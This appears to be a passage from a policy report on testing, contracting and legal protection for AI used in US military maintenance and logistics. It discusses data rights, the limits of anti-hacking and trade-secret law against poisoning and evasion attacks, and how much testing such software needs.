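The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also offers advice on testing AI before operational trials. The office responsible acknowledges on its website that the methods and tools for such tests are still emerging. Jamison (2026) reported in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that a separate manual on cyber testing during development covers all of the department's systems.

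Congress added AI security provisions to the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025. Britain's Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI, in November 2024.

| Document | Whom it binds | What evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| DOD guidebook on developmental testing | Nobody | None; it advises programmes and testers |
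| DOD manual on cyber testing | All parts of DOD | Results of cyber tests during development |
| Defence authorisation act, fiscal year 2026 | DOD, which must write an AI security policy and develop security requirements for suppliers | None from a supplier until a requirement enters its contract |
| NIST taxonomy | Nobody | None; it classifies attacks and defences |
| NSA and partners' 2025 data-security guidance | Nobody | None; it recommends signed records, among other measures |
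| Joint Service Publication 936 | The UK Ministry of Defence, and suppliers if their contracts include it | Documented risk assessments and assurance throughout a system's life |

A buyer can make the voluntary documents' recommendations binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract. For example, the buyer could make following the NSA's advice on signed records a condition of payment. Without such a clause, a supplier can ignore the advice without breaking any rule.

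### Rights to data, models and technical documents

Testers can inspect only what the contract lets them see. DOD's manual tells them to help programme managers write contracts that give access to training data, models and training methods, in enough detail to check the developer's results. This helps with new purchases but doesn't change contracts DOD has already signed.

Suppose an air force pays a company for pump forecasts and owns its repair records, but has no rights to the model. It can compare the forecasts with what happened. But if it later discovers 50 false records, it can't find out how much they changed the model or retrain it without them. When the manufacturer redesigns the pump, the air force has to wait for the company to produce a new version of the model and pay whatever the company charges.

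Inspecting a model and taking it over require different rights. A company could protect its trade secrets by letting testers examine the model on the company's computers without giving them a copy. That might be enough for an independent test, but to retrain the model if the company went out of business, the air force would need the training data, the code and the right to use them. It would also need technical documents, because vibration readings are of little use to engineers who don't know where the sensor sits or what units it uses.

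DOD often lacks the technical documents even for the equipment itself. In *Toward an AI-Powered Logistics Grid for Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Gebhardt (2026) examined government access to technical data on aircraft, ground vehicles and ships. For every system shown, the government lacked this data for most parts. Access was worst for complex components such as engines and avionics, where failure forecasts would be most valuable. Contractors' share of the money awarded for maintenance and repair rose from less than half in fiscal year 2016 to 64 per cent in 2025.

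Gebhardt cites the F/A-18 generator converter unit, the component that LMI studied for DLA. According to a 2019 Inspector General audit, the Navy could not repair the unit or find another supplier because the contractor would not share the technical data. The contractor also did not answer a request for a price. Even a perfect forecast of the unit's failures would not have removed this obstacle.

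Systems with less government access to data also tended to be available less often. Gebhardt concludes that poor access is a root cause of the military's maintenance problems, but the paper shows only a correlation and does not explain its methods. Complexity might explain the correlation, since complex equipment may both break down more often and be more likely to contain proprietary parts. Gebhardt is research director at Govini, which sells software to the defence department and could benefit from the changes the paper recommends. The individual cases are stronger evidence that missing data can block repairs.

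Gebhardt wants DOD to make access to complete technical data a condition of every weapon purchase. Contractors have a legitimate interest in protecting their designs and may charge a high price for this access. But a buyer has the most bargaining power before choosing a supplier, when competitors can still offer better terms.

### Gaps in security clauses and hacking law

Contracts can also require suppliers to protect data. Mohr explains that defence contractors must provide "adequate security" for sensitive information and report cyber incidents. The security required depends on the likelihood and consequences of a loss, but it is unclear how this standard applies to machine learning. Contractors can also report an attack only if somebody notices it.

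The government can sue the company for breaking these terms, but that does nothing to the attacker. Mohr therefore examined two federal laws that might apply to the attacker. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main anti-hacking law, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets owners sue over stolen commercial secrets. The table gives Mohr's conclusions, which no court appears to have tested on a logistics model.

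| Attack | Anti-hacking law | Trade secrets law |
|---|---|---|
| Entering false records in a protected database | Probably applies | Probably applies |
| Planting false data in a public source | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| Evasion with an altered input | Probably does not apply | Probably applies |
| Copying a model by recording its inputs and outputs | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |

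The anti-hacking law covers accessing a computer without permission and damaging it, and someone who posts false data online does neither. Mohr thinks an evasion attack probably doesn't count as damage because it leaves the model unchanged. Trade secret law allows reverse engineering, which includes copying a model from its outputs.

Mohr's view that trade secrets law covers poisoning seems strained. Mohr argues that a poisoner learns a valuable secret, the model's new weakness. But the attacker created that weakness, and the main harm comes from inserting false data rather than taking information.

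Insiders may also be harder to prosecute than Mohr suggests. Mohr argues that people who enter false data exceed their permission to use the system. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which Mohr also discusses, the Supreme Court held that the rule on exceeding access applies when people enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. A mechanic who falsifies an entry may be allowed to use that part of the system. Prosecutors might instead use the law's separate ban on knowingly sending information that causes damage. Neither rule clearly covers a mechanic who leaves a real failure out of the database, although other laws or military discipline might.

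Mohr proposes that Congress extend the anti-hacking law's definition of damage to include harm to a program's output, so that the law would cover evasion attacks. Mohr acknowledges that investigators could then mistake a model's own error for an attack and pursue an innocent person. That risk is serious for maintenance and supply models because staff often can't tell drift from tampering. Mohr also recommends contracts that forbid training on open-source data. This would close one route for poisoning, but a blanket ban could exclude useful public data such as weather records.

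Even a better law would be hard to enforce against a foreign attacker, so contracts that help the force detect and correct false records would probably do more to protect its supplies.

### How much testing support software needs

In November 2025, Hegseth defended faster buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Military Times reported. He was speaking about weapons, but the argument is arguably stronger for maintenance software, because a mechanic can often check its advice and a poor ranking of inspections does far less harm than a misdirected missile. Testing also delays any savings. If a tool would save $500,000 a month, a six-month delay costs $3 million. The delay is worthwhile only if testing reduces the expected cost of errors by more than that, for example by cutting the chance of a $100 million failure by more than three percentage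 points.

The case for heavier testing is that one model's error can affect the whole fleet at once. If each of 200 aircraft has a separate 1 per cent chance of being grounded by a mechanic's misjudgment in a given month, two are grounded on average, and the chance that more than ten are grounded is less than 1 in 100,000. If all 200 instead rely on one model with a 1 per cent chance of an error that grounds them all, the average is still two, but the chance that more than ten are grounded rises to 1 in 100. PANDA serves many types of aircraft, although they do not necessarily share one model.

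Skipping tests may not speed up adoption. A War on the Rocks commentary on generative AI supports removing unnecessary barriers but warns that people will bypass systems they don't trust. Mechanics could react the same way to maintenance AI.

The amount of testing should depend on what the software can do before a person checks it, how many aircraft rely on it and how long an error would go unnoticed. The engine-ranking tool leaves every scheduled inspection in place, so a silent trial and regular monitoring may be enough. Software that postpones inspections needs much stronger evidence. So does software that orders parts two years ahead, because staff might discover a mistake too late to obtain the missing parts.

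DOD's manual already lets testers adjust the scope of testing to the risk. Deciding who should judge that risk is harder, because a programme office under pressure to deliver has a reason to call its own software low-risk. GAO has asked whether the operational test office needs an explicit duty to oversee programmes outside the major weapons category. Its examples were rapid prototypes and classified programmes, not maintenance or supply software.
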